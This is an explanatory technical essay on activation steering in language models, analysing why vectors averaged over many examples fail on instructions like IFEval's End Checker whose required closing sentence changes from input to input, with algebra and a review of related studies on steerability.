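# Why averaged steering vectors fail when the content an instruction requires changes from input to input

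## Steering vectors and three kinds of instruction

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model writes, to change what it writes. The model's weights stay the same, and the prompt need not mention the change. A suitable vector can make the model answer in lowercase, more briefly, or with more flattery. Researchers usually compute the vector by averaging over many examples. This works well for an instruction such as "answer in lowercase letters only" but badly for one such as "end your answer with this exact sentence", where the sentence changes from input to input.

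The term "steering vector" comes from *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, by Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022). They trained a separate vector for each target sentence, adjusting it until GPT-2 produced that sentence. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) avoided training by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for the prompt "Love" and adding the difference while the model continued other texts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged such differences over hundreds of prompt pairs instead of using just one. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) still uses this formula as the standard one.

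### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then processes one layer at a time. GPT-J has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 model has 80. The model predicts the next token from the top layer's output at the last token so far.

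*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass on their results in a transformer, the type of network behind these models. Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it, and adds the result to those numbers. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the token's original numbers and everything that earlier layers have added. From here on, "activation" means the state of the residual stream for one token at one layer, which is 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and tens of thousands in very large models.

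Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which later layers take as input. A vector that a researcher adds to the stream therefore has the same form as a layer's output, and later layers can use it. It stays in the stream unless one of them removes it.

Layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token's residual stream to another's. At the last token of a prompt, these heads can collect the information from earlier tokens that the model uses to begin its answer, so the last token is a natural place to look for the effect of an instruction.

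### Computing the averaged vector

Most early work on steering dealt with broad traits such as sentiment or honesty. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) applied steering to narrower instructions about format, length and wording. The paper defines an instruction as a constraint on the response that a user can attach to many different requests. The request without the constraint is the base query.

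Their procedure starts from a pair of prompts. One is a base query, "List some facts about Lionel Messi". The other is the same query with the instruction added, for instance that the output should be valid JSON (a format for structured data). The researchers run the model on both prompts and record the activation at the last input token, at some chosen layer. Call these activations x and x⁺. The per-example difference is x⁺ − x. They repeat this for N base queries and take the mean:

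v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

This is the averaged vector v. Stolfo and colleagues had about 450 examples of each format instruction, some of which they kept for validation. For instructions to include a particular word, they used only 20. They then divided v by its length to get a vector u of length one, which specifies the direction to push but not how far.

To steer, they multiply u by a strength c and add the product to the activation at one layer, at every token:

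x′ → x′ + c·u

They apply the vector at every token because models tend to drift away from an instruction as the response gets longer. Panickssery and colleagues instead added the vector only to tokens after the user's prompt. They built their pairs from multiple-choice questions, each with an appended answer letter that either did or did not match the target behaviour, and read the activations at that letter.

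The layer to steer has to be found by trial. Stolfo and colleagues tested a range of layers on held-out queries and kept the one at which the model followed the instruction most often. They excluded layers where steering seemed to damage the writing. As a rough test, they checked whether a second, smaller model could predict a response far too easily, which probably meant that the response just repeated the same few characters. If no layer improved on the unsteered model, they didn't steer.

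### Choosing the strength

The multiplier on a steering vector must be large enough to change the output but small enough not to ruin the text. Panickssery and colleagues saw the quality of open-ended answers fall as they raised the multiplier, so they limited its range. They also used the same multiplier for every input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that this ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same vector is added whether or not the activation needs it.

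For format instructions Stolfo and colleagues compute the strength afresh from the activation in front of them:

c = z̄ − x′·u, where z̄ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ⁺·u

The product x′·u measures how far the current activation already reaches along the steering direction. The number z̄ is how far activations reach along it, on average, when the prompt does contain the instruction. So c is the shortfall. Since u has length one, u·u = 1, and the steered activation satisfies

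(x′ + c·u)·u = x′·u + c = z̄

The rule moves every activation to the same level along u, the level typical of prompts that contain the instruction, and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. If z̄ were 50, for example, the rule would raise an activation at 8 along u by 42, raise one at 47 by 3, and lower one at 55 by 5.

Stolfo and colleagues list as a limitation that their method uses a fixed steering weight throughout the response. By their own formula, however, the weight c changes from token to token, while the target z̄ and the direction u stay fixed. The method therefore adapts to its input only through c, and changing c does not change u.

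For some instructions, only the steering strength needs to vary. Stolfo and colleagues computed a direction for conciseness from prompts such as "The answer should be brief" and set the strength by hand. When asked for a movie plot, the model Phi-3 wrote 15 sentences without steering, three at a strength of 20, and one at 40.

### What the averaging is for

The difference for a single query is not enough on its own. The subtraction removes much of what the query contributes, since the query appears in both prompts, but not all of it. An instruction to answer in JSON affects a request for facts about a footballer somewhat differently from a request for a poem, and the per-example difference includes that interaction.

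Suppose each per-example difference is a part s that the instruction contributes everywhere, plus a part rᵢ peculiar to the i-th example. Then

v = s + (1/N) Σ rᵢ

If the parts specific to each example point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the size of their mean over N examples falls in proportion to 1/√N. With 450 examples, the mean would be about a twentieth the size of the specific part in a single example. Stolfo and colleagues say they average to capture what belongs to the instruction independently of the base query. Panickssery and colleagues similarly use hundreds of pairs to reduce noise, and they report that vectors from a single pair did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts.

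Some direct evidence suggests that the common part relates to the intended instruction. Stolfo and colleagues multiplied their averaged vectors by the matrix that converts the model's final activation into token scores, and looked at which tokens scored highest. The top tokens for the JSON vector included an opening brace and "json". Those for the lowercase vector included "lower" and "lowest", but also "russ", which is harder to explain.

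The cancelling depends on the assumption because averaging cannot distinguish useful components from noise. An unwanted peculiarity that appears in most of the examples will survive the average, and a useful component that changes direction from example to example will shrink along with the noise.

### Three kinds of instruction

Whether this matters depends on what an instruction requires of the response from one request to the next.

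(a) The instruction may require a fixed property. "Answer in lowercase" requires lowercase text whether the response is a list of facts about Messi or a poem about California.

(b) It may require output that varies but that the model can infer from the query and a general idea of the task. "Translate this word into French" requires a different answer for each word, and an answer in JSON needs different fields for a footballer than for a recipe.

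(c) It may require output that varies because the instruction itself supplies the content. For example, "End with this exact sentence" is incomplete until someone specifies the sentence. The part that varies is the instruction's argument, like the argument of a mathematical function.

The required content is constant in (a), depends on the query in (b), and depends on the argument in (c). An instruction belongs to (b) rather than (c) if a competent writer could still comply with the argument hidden. For example, a writer given the word "river" and told only "translate into French" can comply, but one asked for an essay and told only "end with the required sentence" can't, because they don't know the sentence.

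Averaged vectors can work even when the right output changes from input to input, as it does in (b). Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed this with simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite, its French translation or a country's capital. They wrote prompts containing several worked examples of a task, followed by a new word to complete. Each prompt could have a different answer. They then averaged the model's internal activity over many such prompts and added the result to a prompt containing only a new word.

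The crudest version, an average of activations at the last token, got GPT-J to produce the right antonym for 24.3% of new words. Across six tasks, it raised accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%. For a more careful version, Todd and colleagues fed the model prompts whose worked examples had scrambled answers, replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. For GPT-J, they took the ten heads with the largest effect and summed their average outputs to form the function vector. It raised accuracy on the six tasks to 57.5%. In the largest Llama 2 model, a function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

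These percentages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model could answer when given ten worked examples. The answers were also short, mostly a single word, and the method differs slightly from the one above in that it averages the outputs of selected heads and subtracts nothing. These reservations matter little here, because both versions average over prompts with different correct answers, and a model steered with the result still gives the opposite of a word that was in none of them. Todd and colleagues interpret the vector as triggering a procedure that the model then applies to whatever word is in the prompt. They point out that the vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, as one would expect if later layers have to carry out the procedure. On that reading, the vector only has to identify the task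 and contains no antonyms.

The approach works well enough that researchers still use it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests function vectors on antonyms, past tenses and French translation, and *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) uses them to study word translation.

Not every instruction in (b) is easy to steer. Stolfo and colleagues found that, for three of their four models, steering towards JSON didn't help at any layer when the prompt contained no written instruction. Steering can fail for reasons unrelated to varying content, so a failure in (c) doesn't by itself show that varying content was the cause.

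Whether an instruction is of type (a) or type (c) also depends on which examples are averaged. "Respond in German" and "respond in Urdu" are the same instruction with different arguments, but Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each language, so the requirement never changes within the German set. They also computed a separate vector for each word in instructions to include a given word. Fixing the argument in this way turns an instruction of type (c) into one of type (a), but it requires a vector for every value the argument can take. This is practical for a few dozen languages, but not for sentences, because there are too many possible sentences.

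### IFEval and the End Checker

Comparing the three kinds requires instructions that a response clearly either follows or doesn't. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built such a set, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human graders are slow and expensive, and language models make mistakes when grading, so they used only instructions that a short program can check, such as writing a certain number of words, including a keyword or avoiding commas. IFEval has 25 types of instruction and 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists several later benchmarks with more varied constraints, but still describes IFEval as the benchmark that introduced checking by program.

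Arguments are the rule in IFEval rather than the exception. Of its 25 types, 17 leave a slot for a number, a word, a language or a phrase. Many of the slots take a small number, as in "exactly 3 bullet points". The type known as the End Checker takes a whole phrase or sentence. Its template asks the model to finish with an exact phrase and to write nothing after it, and the phrases in the prompts have little in common:

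- "Is there anything else I can help with?"
- "Hope you agree with me."
- "Follow the 5 steps listed above, and you will be successful."
- "Naomi thanks you for reading."

Some instructions fit the request they come with. For example, one requires a poem about missing one's classes to end by asking for a refund for them. Even then, nobody could infer the exact wording of that ending from the topic.

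Scoring is all or nothing, so a close paraphrase of the required sentence gets no credit. The test cases that accompany Google's checking script, in a copy on the code-hosting site GitVerse, show that the script ignores capitalization and stray spaces or line breaks around the phrase, but not text added after it. A response that closes with "this is the end." passes when the required ending is "This is the end." A response that reads "This will fail. Paris is cool." fails when the required ending is "This will fail."

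Zhou and colleagues call this the strict score. They add a loose score because strict matching rejects some responses that a person would accept, such as the right sentence in bold, where the asterisks prevent a match. For the loose score, the program checks the original response and seven versions made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The response passes if any of the eight passes. Under the loose score, the End Checker accepts the required sentence in bold and allows one extra line after it, such as "Hope it helps." Stolfo and colleagues report the loose score.

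Neither score measures the rest of the response, so an answer containing only the closing sentence would pass. A pass also does not always mean that steering produced that sentence. A chat model might well end by asking whether there is anything else it can help with, regardless of the steering vector, but it is very unlikely to thank the reader on Naomi's behalf without steering.

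## The closing-sentence experiment

The evidence that averaged vectors fail on closing sentences comes from format experiments that Stolfo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They steered four chat models that are small by current standards: Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B, and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They tested the models on the 163 IFEval prompts about response format, which cover 13 types of instruction, including the End Checker.

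### How GPT-4o wrote the examples

An IFEval prompt combines a request with instructions, so the researchers first separated them. They gave the language model GPT-4o each prompt with a list of its instructions and told it to remove those instructions and change nothing else. For example, a request for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and without commas loses the part about commas but keeps the Shakespearean style. The researchers then had GPT-4o add each format instruction to each of the resulting base queries, one instruction at a time. After they removed the combinations that also occurred in the test set, about 450 examples of each instruction remained.

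The researchers showed GPT-4o what to add by naming the type of instruction and including one randomly chosen example of that type. A "lowercase" instruction leaves little to decide, but an End Checker instruction needs a sentence, which changes from example to example. The paper doesn't report how many different sentences the 450 examples contain. At least five of Zhou and colleagues' End Checker prompts require the same one, "Is there anything else I can help with?", and GPT-4o may sometimes have copied it from the example it was given. If it did so often, this sentence would contribute a good deal to the average.

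### Accuracy with and without the written instruction

Stolfo and colleagues tested every model with and without the written instruction in the prompt. Without it, the prompt contained only the base query, so a response could comply only through steering or by luck. When the instruction was present, steering could only reinforce it.

When the prompt left out the instruction, the unsteered models still followed it about 10% of the time, because some responses comply by accident, such as a short answer that happens to contain no comma. Steering raised the rate to about 30% on all four models, or from about 16 of 163 prompts to about 49.

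Stolfo and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether these gains were due to chance. The test compares how many prompts steering turned from a fail to a pass with how many it turned from a pass to a fail. Without text instructions, the gain was significant at the 1% level on all four models. With them, the unsteered models already followed between 60% and 90% of the instructions. Stolfo and colleagues describe a noticeable gain from steering on two of the models in this setting, but only the gain on Phi-3 was significant.

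The gains were largest where the required property is the same for every input. When responses had to be all lowercase or all capitals, Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma complied more often with only the vector than with only the written instruction. Format vectors computed on the chat versions of Gemma 2 also raised accuracy when added to the base versions, which have had no training in following instructions. On the smaller Gemma, these vectors worked better than vectors computed on the base model itself.

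A response could pass and still be badly written. When the researchers steered Phi-3 towards capital letters and asked for a story about a film villain, it wrote a list that kept repeating the same few lines about the villain's redemption. To measure this loss of quality, they had GPT-4o grade responses using a few yes-or-no questions about each query. Steering without the written instruction lowered the grades about as much as putting the instruction in the prompt did.

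### The End Checker result

Stolfo and colleagues broke down Phi-3's results without text instructions by instruction type. Steering helped a lot with the lowercase and highlighted-text instructions. It was less effective on instructions such as End Checker, which requires a specific closing sentence. They suggest that because the vector is averaged over examples with different closing sentences, it "likely fails to capture the specific sentence" that each case requires.

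The word "likely" is justified because the paper contains no experiment that isolates the cause, such as a comparison of examples that share a closing sentence with examples that don't.

The result also has less evidence behind it than it appears to. For the End Checker without text, steering Phi-3 didn't help at any layer on the held-out validation examples, so the researchers left the model unsteered at test time. The "steered" and "unsteered" test scores therefore both come from the unsteered model and don't measure the vector's effect. All the evidence that the vector fails comes from the validation runs.

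### Which instructions had a useful layer

Stolfo and colleagues list the layer they chose for each instruction on each model. The table below shows how many of the four models they found a layer on for each instruction.

| Instruction | Argument | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | none | 4 | 4 |
| All lowercase | none | 4 | 3 |
| No commas | none | 4 | 3 |
| Some words in capitals | a number | 4 | 3 |
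| Bullet points | an exact number | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted sections | a minimum number | 4 | 3 |
| Quotation marks around the response | none | 3 | 3 |
| JSON | none | 1 | 3 |
| Title in angular brackets | none | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple sections | a number and a heading word | 0 | 3 |
| End Checker | a sentence | 0 | 3 |
| Constrained Response | a list of permitted answers | 0 | 0 |

The End Checker row fits the explanation well. When the prompt left out the text instruction, the model could get the required sentence only from the vector, and no model improved. When the prompt included the instruction, and therefore the sentence, a vector computed in the same way helped three of the four models, perhaps by strengthening a general tendency to obey the instruction. The larger Gemma did not benefit, but it may have had little room to improve.

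However, the JSON instruction shows nearly the same pattern, and it takes no argument. Steering helped only Mistral without text, and it helped the other three models with text. So an instruction can fail without text and succeed with it even when no content is missing from the average. One possible reason is that a single missing bracket makes a whole JSON response invalid.

Three instructions take a number as their argument, and steering without text helped with all three on every model, even though the number varies between examples just as the closing sentence does. A response can satisfy these instructions by chance. One with six highlighted sections passes whether the instruction asked for at least two or at least five, and a model steered towards bullet points will sometimes write exactly three when the instruction asks for three. The explanation is consistent with these results if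 it covers only arguments that a response is very unlikely to satisfy by chance, such as most closing sentences.

The languages, each with its own vector, support this more directly. Without a text instruction, steering helped on all four models for six of the 19 languages: Bulgarian, Finnish, German, Italian, Portuguese and Russian. It helped on no model only for Gujarati and Punjabi. An averaged vector can evidently carry the value of an argument when all its examples share that value. This doesn't show that it could carry a closing sentence, which is an exact string of words rather than a broad property of the whole response, as a language is.

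Stolfo and colleagues give a different reason for Constrained Response, which asks the model to pick one of a few set phrases such as "My answer is yes", and for titles in double angular brackets. The vectors sometimes pushed the model too hard towards tokens associated with the instruction, and it produced runs of repeated characters such as "<<<". When given the instructions as text, the models followed both almost perfectly without steering, so steering could add little.

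The entry for multiple sections is zero for a different reason. The researchers rejected any layer at which even one validation response looked degenerate, however many responses followed the instruction. On Phi-3 without text, this check ruled out a layer they would otherwise have chosen for multiple sections. IFEval's script checks only for section headings, so a degenerate response made up of headings can pass.

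A zero can therefore mean that steering had no effect, or that it had an effect but ruined the text. For the End Checker, the paper doesn't distinguish between the two, and it gives no example responses. Examples could have shown how much of the instruction the vector conveyed. If the model had ended every response with some polite sentence of its own, the vector would have conveyed that a closing sentence was required, but not which one. Unchanged responses would have meant that it conveyed neither.

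### How much eight examples can bear

Stolfo and colleagues used eight validation examples for each instruction. Suppose the End Checker vector made a model end with the right sentence 10% of the time, and the unsteered model never did. The chance of no successes in eight attempts would be 0.9⁸, or 43%, so a failure on one model would be weak evidence that the vector has no effect. If the true rate were 30%, the chance would be about 6%.

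Finding no success on four models is stronger evidence than finding none on one. If the vector's true success rate were 10% on each model and all 32 attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 3%. The researchers also tried several layers per model, which gave the vector more opportunities to succeed. The validation runs make a large effect very unlikely, though they can't exclude an occasional success.

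However, the validation procedure put the End Checker at a disadvantage. To save time, the researchers cut validation responses off after 384 tokens, or somewhat under 300 words, whereas test responses could run to 2,048 tokens. A response that is cut off has no closing sentence to check, and many IFEval queries ask for essays, stories or blog posts. The same limit would hurt JSON, which needs its final bracket, but not lowercase or highlighting, which a script can recognize in half a response. The limit can't fully explain the failure, because three models still improved on the End Checker in validation with text, which had the same limit, so some responses must have finished in time. But it does make the failure without text weaker evidence.

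The small number of examples also weakens the positive results. One extra pass out of eight was enough for a layer to count as an improvement, and the researchers chose among several layers. With text, they chose layer 18 for the End Checker on Phi-3, layer 24 on Mistral and layer 5 on the smaller Gemma. When layers tied, they took the earliest, and layer 5 is the lowest they list for that Gemma on any instruction, so it may well have tied with many others on the eight examples.

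The with-text results could also establish only a very large gain for the End Checker, and without text there was no steering to measure. Stolfo and colleagues show its accuracy as bars in a chart, without printed values, and don't state how many of the 163 prompts belong to it. The average is between 12 and 13 prompts per type. If the End Checker had 12, each response would move its accuracy by about eight percentage points. To reach the 1% level on a two-sided McNemar's test, steering would have to turn at least eight of the 12 from a fail into a pass without turning any pass into a fail.

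The researchers also tried only one steering strength at each layer for format instructions, the one their formula gives to bring activations up to the typical level z̄. At the last token of the base queries used for the average, the mean rise is exactly the length of the averaged vector:

z̄ − (1/N) Σ xᵢ·u = v·u = ‖v‖

If the per-example differences point in many directions, their average is short, and the formula also gives a weak push. So the End Checker vector could have failed because it pointed the wrong way or because the push was too small. For instructions to include a given word, the researchers noticed that the formula's strength was sometimes too low to have an effect, and they tried higher strengths. They did not do this for the End Checker.

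### The scattered differences

Besides the steering results, Stolfo and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about the vectors themselves. They plotted the per-example differences at layer 20 of Phi-3 using t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat page. Each point is one example, coloured by the instruction it contains.

The differences for no commas, lowercase, JSON, titles and quotation marks each form a well-separated cluster. Those for all capitals and for some words in capitals lie close together, as expected for such similar instructions. The differences for End Checker and Constrained Response form no clear cluster, and the researchers suggest that the model represents these two instructions less distinctly.

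t-SNE is designed to keep points close together on the page if they are close together in the original space. A tight cluster is fair evidence that adding the instruction changes the activations in a similar way from one query to the next. If the End Checker points have no common cluster, the change probably varies more, and an average over them will lose more of what each one contains. To this extent, the plot is consistent with the explanation.

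But t-SNE stretches some distances and shrinks others, and the picture depends on the settings, so the width of a cluster and the gaps between clusters are unreliable guides to the real distances. We can't tell from the plot how large a component the End Checker differences share, and the size of that component determines how much remains after averaging. Vectors can share a sizeable component and still look scattered if the rest of each vector is larger.

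It also doesn't show why the points scatter. The closing sentence is the obvious candidate, but the differences may also vary because of the base queries, or because Phi-3 followed the instruction in only some examples. The researchers did not filter out examples where the model failed to follow the instruction, which they list as a limitation. The points for Constrained Response also scatter, even though IFEval's prompts of this type offer the same few phrases. Unless GPT-4o generated many others, that scatter must come mostly from something other than a changing argument.

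Clustering is a poor predictor of whether steering will work. The JSON and title instructions form clear clusters on Phi-3, yet no layer was useful for steering toward either one when the prompt omitted the text instruction.

A more direct measurement would compare End Checker differences that share a closing sentence with differences that don't. If the sentence causes the scatter, the differences that share one should be much more alike. Stolfo and colleagues report similarities between activations only for five other instructions: quotation marks, lowercase, JSON, Urdu and German. They also don't list the most favoured tokens for the End Checker vector, so we don't know whether its average favoured a stock phrase, words for ending, or nothing recognizable.

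The simplest missing experiment is to use the same closing sentence throughout. One could add "end with 'Hope you agree with me.'" to all 450 base queries, average the differences, and steer with the result. If the model then ended its responses with that sentence, the changing sentences would be the likely cause of the original failure. If it still didn't, the cause would have to be something else, possibly timing. The End Checker is the only one of the 12 instructions in the table that concerns only the last words of the response, and the researchers computed its vector from activations recorded before the model had written anything.

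## The view that averaging removes the content that differs

Stolfo and colleagues explain the End Checker's failure by saying that a vector averaged over many closing sentences probably doesn't capture any particular one. Writing this idea as simple algebra gives its strongest form and shows how much of each sentence would remain in the average.

For an instruction such as "answer in lowercase", we can treat a per-example difference as a common part plus noise. For the End Checker, some of what differs between examples is exactly what the model needs. So let example i require sentence k, and split its difference into three parts:

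dᵢ = m + aₖ + eᵢ

Every example shares m, which might include a general tendency to obey instructions about endings. The part aₖ belongs to sentence k and stays the same whichever base query the sentence comes with. The remainder, eᵢ, is noise, such as the way the instruction interacts with one particular query. If K sentences are equally common among N examples, the averaged vector is

v = m + (1/K) Σ aₖ + (1/N) Σ eᵢ

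Averaging leaves the common part unchanged. It shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√N, which is the reason for averaging. But it also shrinks the part specific to each sentence to 1/K of its size.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose m has length 2, each of ten equally common sentences has its own aₖ of length 3, m and the aₖ are all at right angles to one another, and there is no noise. A single difference then has length √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.61, and most of it comes from aₖ, the part specific to that sentence.

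Averaging reduces the component along each sentence to 3/10 = 0.3 and leaves the common part at 2, so the averaged vector has length √(2² + 10 × 0.3²) ≈ 2.21.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how far they agree in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Between one difference and the average, it is

(2 × 2 + 3 × 0.3) / (3.61 × 2.21) ≈ 0.61

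The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of sentences. For the fourth column, the averaged vector is stretched to the length of a single difference, 3.61.

| Different sentences | Length of average | Component along one sentence | The same after stretching | Cosine with one difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.61 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.5 | 1.86 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2.21 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
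| 450 | 2.00 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.56 |

Steering harder does not recover the sentence, because it scales every part of the average equally. With ten sentences, stretching the average to full length raises the sentence's component only from 0.3 to about 0.49. Multiplying the average by ten would bring that component back to 3, but it would also raise the common part to 20 and the components of the other nine sentences to 3. No steering strength therefore favours "Hope you agree with me." over "Naomi thanks you for reading."

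Some sentences may be more common than others. A sentence that appears in a fraction p of the examples keeps a component of 3p. If GPT-4o had ended 40% of the examples with "Is there anything else I can help with?", that sentence's component would be 1.2. The vector would then push every response towards that ending, including responses that should end differently.

The vectors for real closing sentences are unlikely to be at right angles to each other either, because the sentences have features in common. Many of them address the reader, and all of them come at the end of a response. Whatever they share behaves like m and remains after averaging. The averaged vector could therefore push the model towards closing remarks in general, if the model represents them as a category.

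*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) proves a related result for a model that receives three values, A, B and C. The proof expresses the activation as an overall mean plus a term for each value and for each combination of values. Averaging over all inputs with the same step B − A removes the terms for A, B and C alone, and subtracting the overall mean then leaves the steering vector for that step. A second equation groups the inputs by the result, C + B − A, and gives a vector for that result. The same activations can therefore yield a vector for the step or for the result, depending on how we group the inputs before averaging. Likewise, we can average End Checker examples by instruction type, which keeps m, or by sentence, which keeps m + aₖ.

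Losing this content does no harm when the model can work it out from the new prompt, as it can with Todd and colleagues' function vectors.

### Whether the content is there to be removed

This explanation assumes that aₖ exists. Researchers record the activations at the last token of the prompt, but the model might not represent the closing sentence there. Attention heads could instead retrieve it from earlier in the prompt when the response is about to end. In that case, the per-example differences would contain no representation of the sentence for averaging to remove.

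The best evidence that an instruction's argument can be present at the last token comes from Stolfo and colleagues' work on single words. Steering with a word's own vector made Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma use that word more often, both with and without a text instruction.

To exclude words, they first computed vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word w does not appear in the answer" and scored tokens against these vectors. The forbidden word scored highly, so adding the vector would have made the model more likely to use it. They then computed the vector for including the word and subtracted it instead, which worked. The vectors evidently encoded the word even when the instruction was to avoid it, and averaging over base queries preserved the word because it was the same in all of them.

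This supports the algebra for one-word arguments. A closing sentence has several words in a fixed order, and the model doesn't use them until the end of the response, so the sentence may not be present at the last token of the prompt the way a one-word argument is.

### Directional agreement as a predictor

If the parts that vary are large compared with the common part, the per-example differences should point in different directions. Researchers can measure this before steering. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured directional agreement as the mean cosine between each per-example difference and the averaged vector.

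They tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes. In one set, programmers ask the model to accept a neutral change to its goals, and the answer that matches the target behaviour is to consent. Following Panickssery and colleagues, they took the difference between two answers to each question, one that matched the target behaviour and one that didn't. For each set, they averaged 250 of these differences to make the vector and tested it on 500 other questions.

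They measured success with logits, the scores the model gives to the two possible answers. The effect of steering is the change in the matching answer's lead over the other. They called a question anti-steerable if steering moved this lead the wrong way. About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

Datasets with higher directional agreement had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, which are questions the vector moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, reports mean effects of 2.12 to 3.15 logits on the six most steerable datasets, enough to multiply the odds of the matching answer over the other by about 8 to 23. On these datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions were anti-steerable. On the six least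 steerable datasets, about half were, as one would expect from a vector with no systematic effect.

Braun also measured the cancellation directly, by comparing the length of the individual differences with the length of their average. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The spread of lengths within a dataset, relative to their mean length, hardly varied between datasets. This suggests that low steerability came from differences pointing in different directions rather than from variation in their lengths.

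We can estimate the cosines from these ratios. The mean of dᵢ·v over all examples is v·v = ‖v‖², so if the differences all have about the same length L, their mean cosine with v is about ‖v‖/L. A ratio of two therefore corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.5, and a ratio above four corresponds to a mean cosine below about 0.25.

In the worked example with ten sentences, the imaginary End Checker had a cosine of 0.61. This is higher than the cosine for the most steerable of Braun's datasets, even though the End Checker's averaged vector pushes equally towards all ten endings. Directional agreement measures how much the examples share, but an instruction can fail because it requires something they don't share. Increasing the number of sentences from ten to 450 lowers the cosine only from 0.61 to 0.56, but it reduces the component along each sentence by a factor of 45.

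So low agreement suggests that an averaged vector may fail, but the vector can also fail despite high agreement when the instruction has an argument. Failure despite high agreement is less of a concern for Braun's datasets, because the target behaviour is the same in every example.

### Separation of the two classes

Braun and colleagues tested a second predictor, which compares the shift between the two classes of activations with the spread inside each class. They drew a line through the mean of the activations with matching answers and the mean of those with non-matching answers, and projected every activation onto it. They then computed

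d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two means along the line and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances. A d′ of 4 means that the two groups are four typical spreads apart and barely overlap. At a d′ of 1 they overlap heavily.

The two groups were fully separate along the line for the most steerable datasets and overlapped for the least steerable. Datasets with higher d′ had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. This makes sense because the method moves every activation by the same amount, and a single shift can carry most of one group over to the other only if the groups are compact.

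In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this kind of test to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety). They computed a vector at each layer and defined steerability as the slope of the line relating the matching answer's lead to the steering strength.

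Directional agreement correlated with steerability at between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. A signal-to-noise ratio did slightly better overall, at between 0.69 and 0.82. It divides the squared length of the averaged vector by the total variance of the activations within the two classes:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

A correlation like this could arise just because some layers or datasets score higher on everything. Across all the models, the correlation for directional agreement was still 0.68 after controlling for layer and 0.65 after controlling for dataset. The correlation for the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.74 in both cases.

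Some of the correlation may be automatic, however, because both groups steered with the averaged vector at its natural length or at fixed multiples of it. When the differences disagree, the averaged vector is short, and adding a short vector usually has a small effect even if it points in a good direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai partly checked this on their persona datasets. For most of the models, the full ratio predicted steerability better than its numerator, the squared length, did alone. Braun's counts of anti-steerable questions are also less open to this objection, because shortening a vector doesn't usually reverse its effect.

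Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, report a seemingly opposite result. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits and the personas of pirates and public figures, and had GPT-4.1 grade the free-text answers. The separation between their positive and negative examples didn't predict steering success (r = −0.045, p = 0.756).

Both findings can be right. Bas and Novak measured the size of the difference between the two classes, whereas directional agreement ignores size and d′ divides it by the spread. A large difference with an even larger spread would score high on their measure and low on d′. But their study had models write whole answers, as IFEval does, while all the evidence for directional agreement and d′ comes from multiple-choice questions, so these two measures may predict less about open-ended writing.

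### When agreement rises and steering doesn't improve

If steering fails because the differences disagree, raising their agreement should help. Braun in effect tried this by computing vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which used an appended answer, an opening instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or some combination of these.

Instructions and worked examples made the differences much more closely aligned. In most datasets, when prompts had an instruction and no appended answer, a vector computed from only ten pairs of prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full set. But no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering than the others.

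The decomposition suggests why. Putting the same instruction in front of every positive example enlarges m, but the addition may reflect the instruction's wording more than the behaviour, so the vector can become more consistent without becoming more useful. Braun also suggests that the tests may have favoured vectors computed from the format with no instruction or worked examples, because every test used that format.

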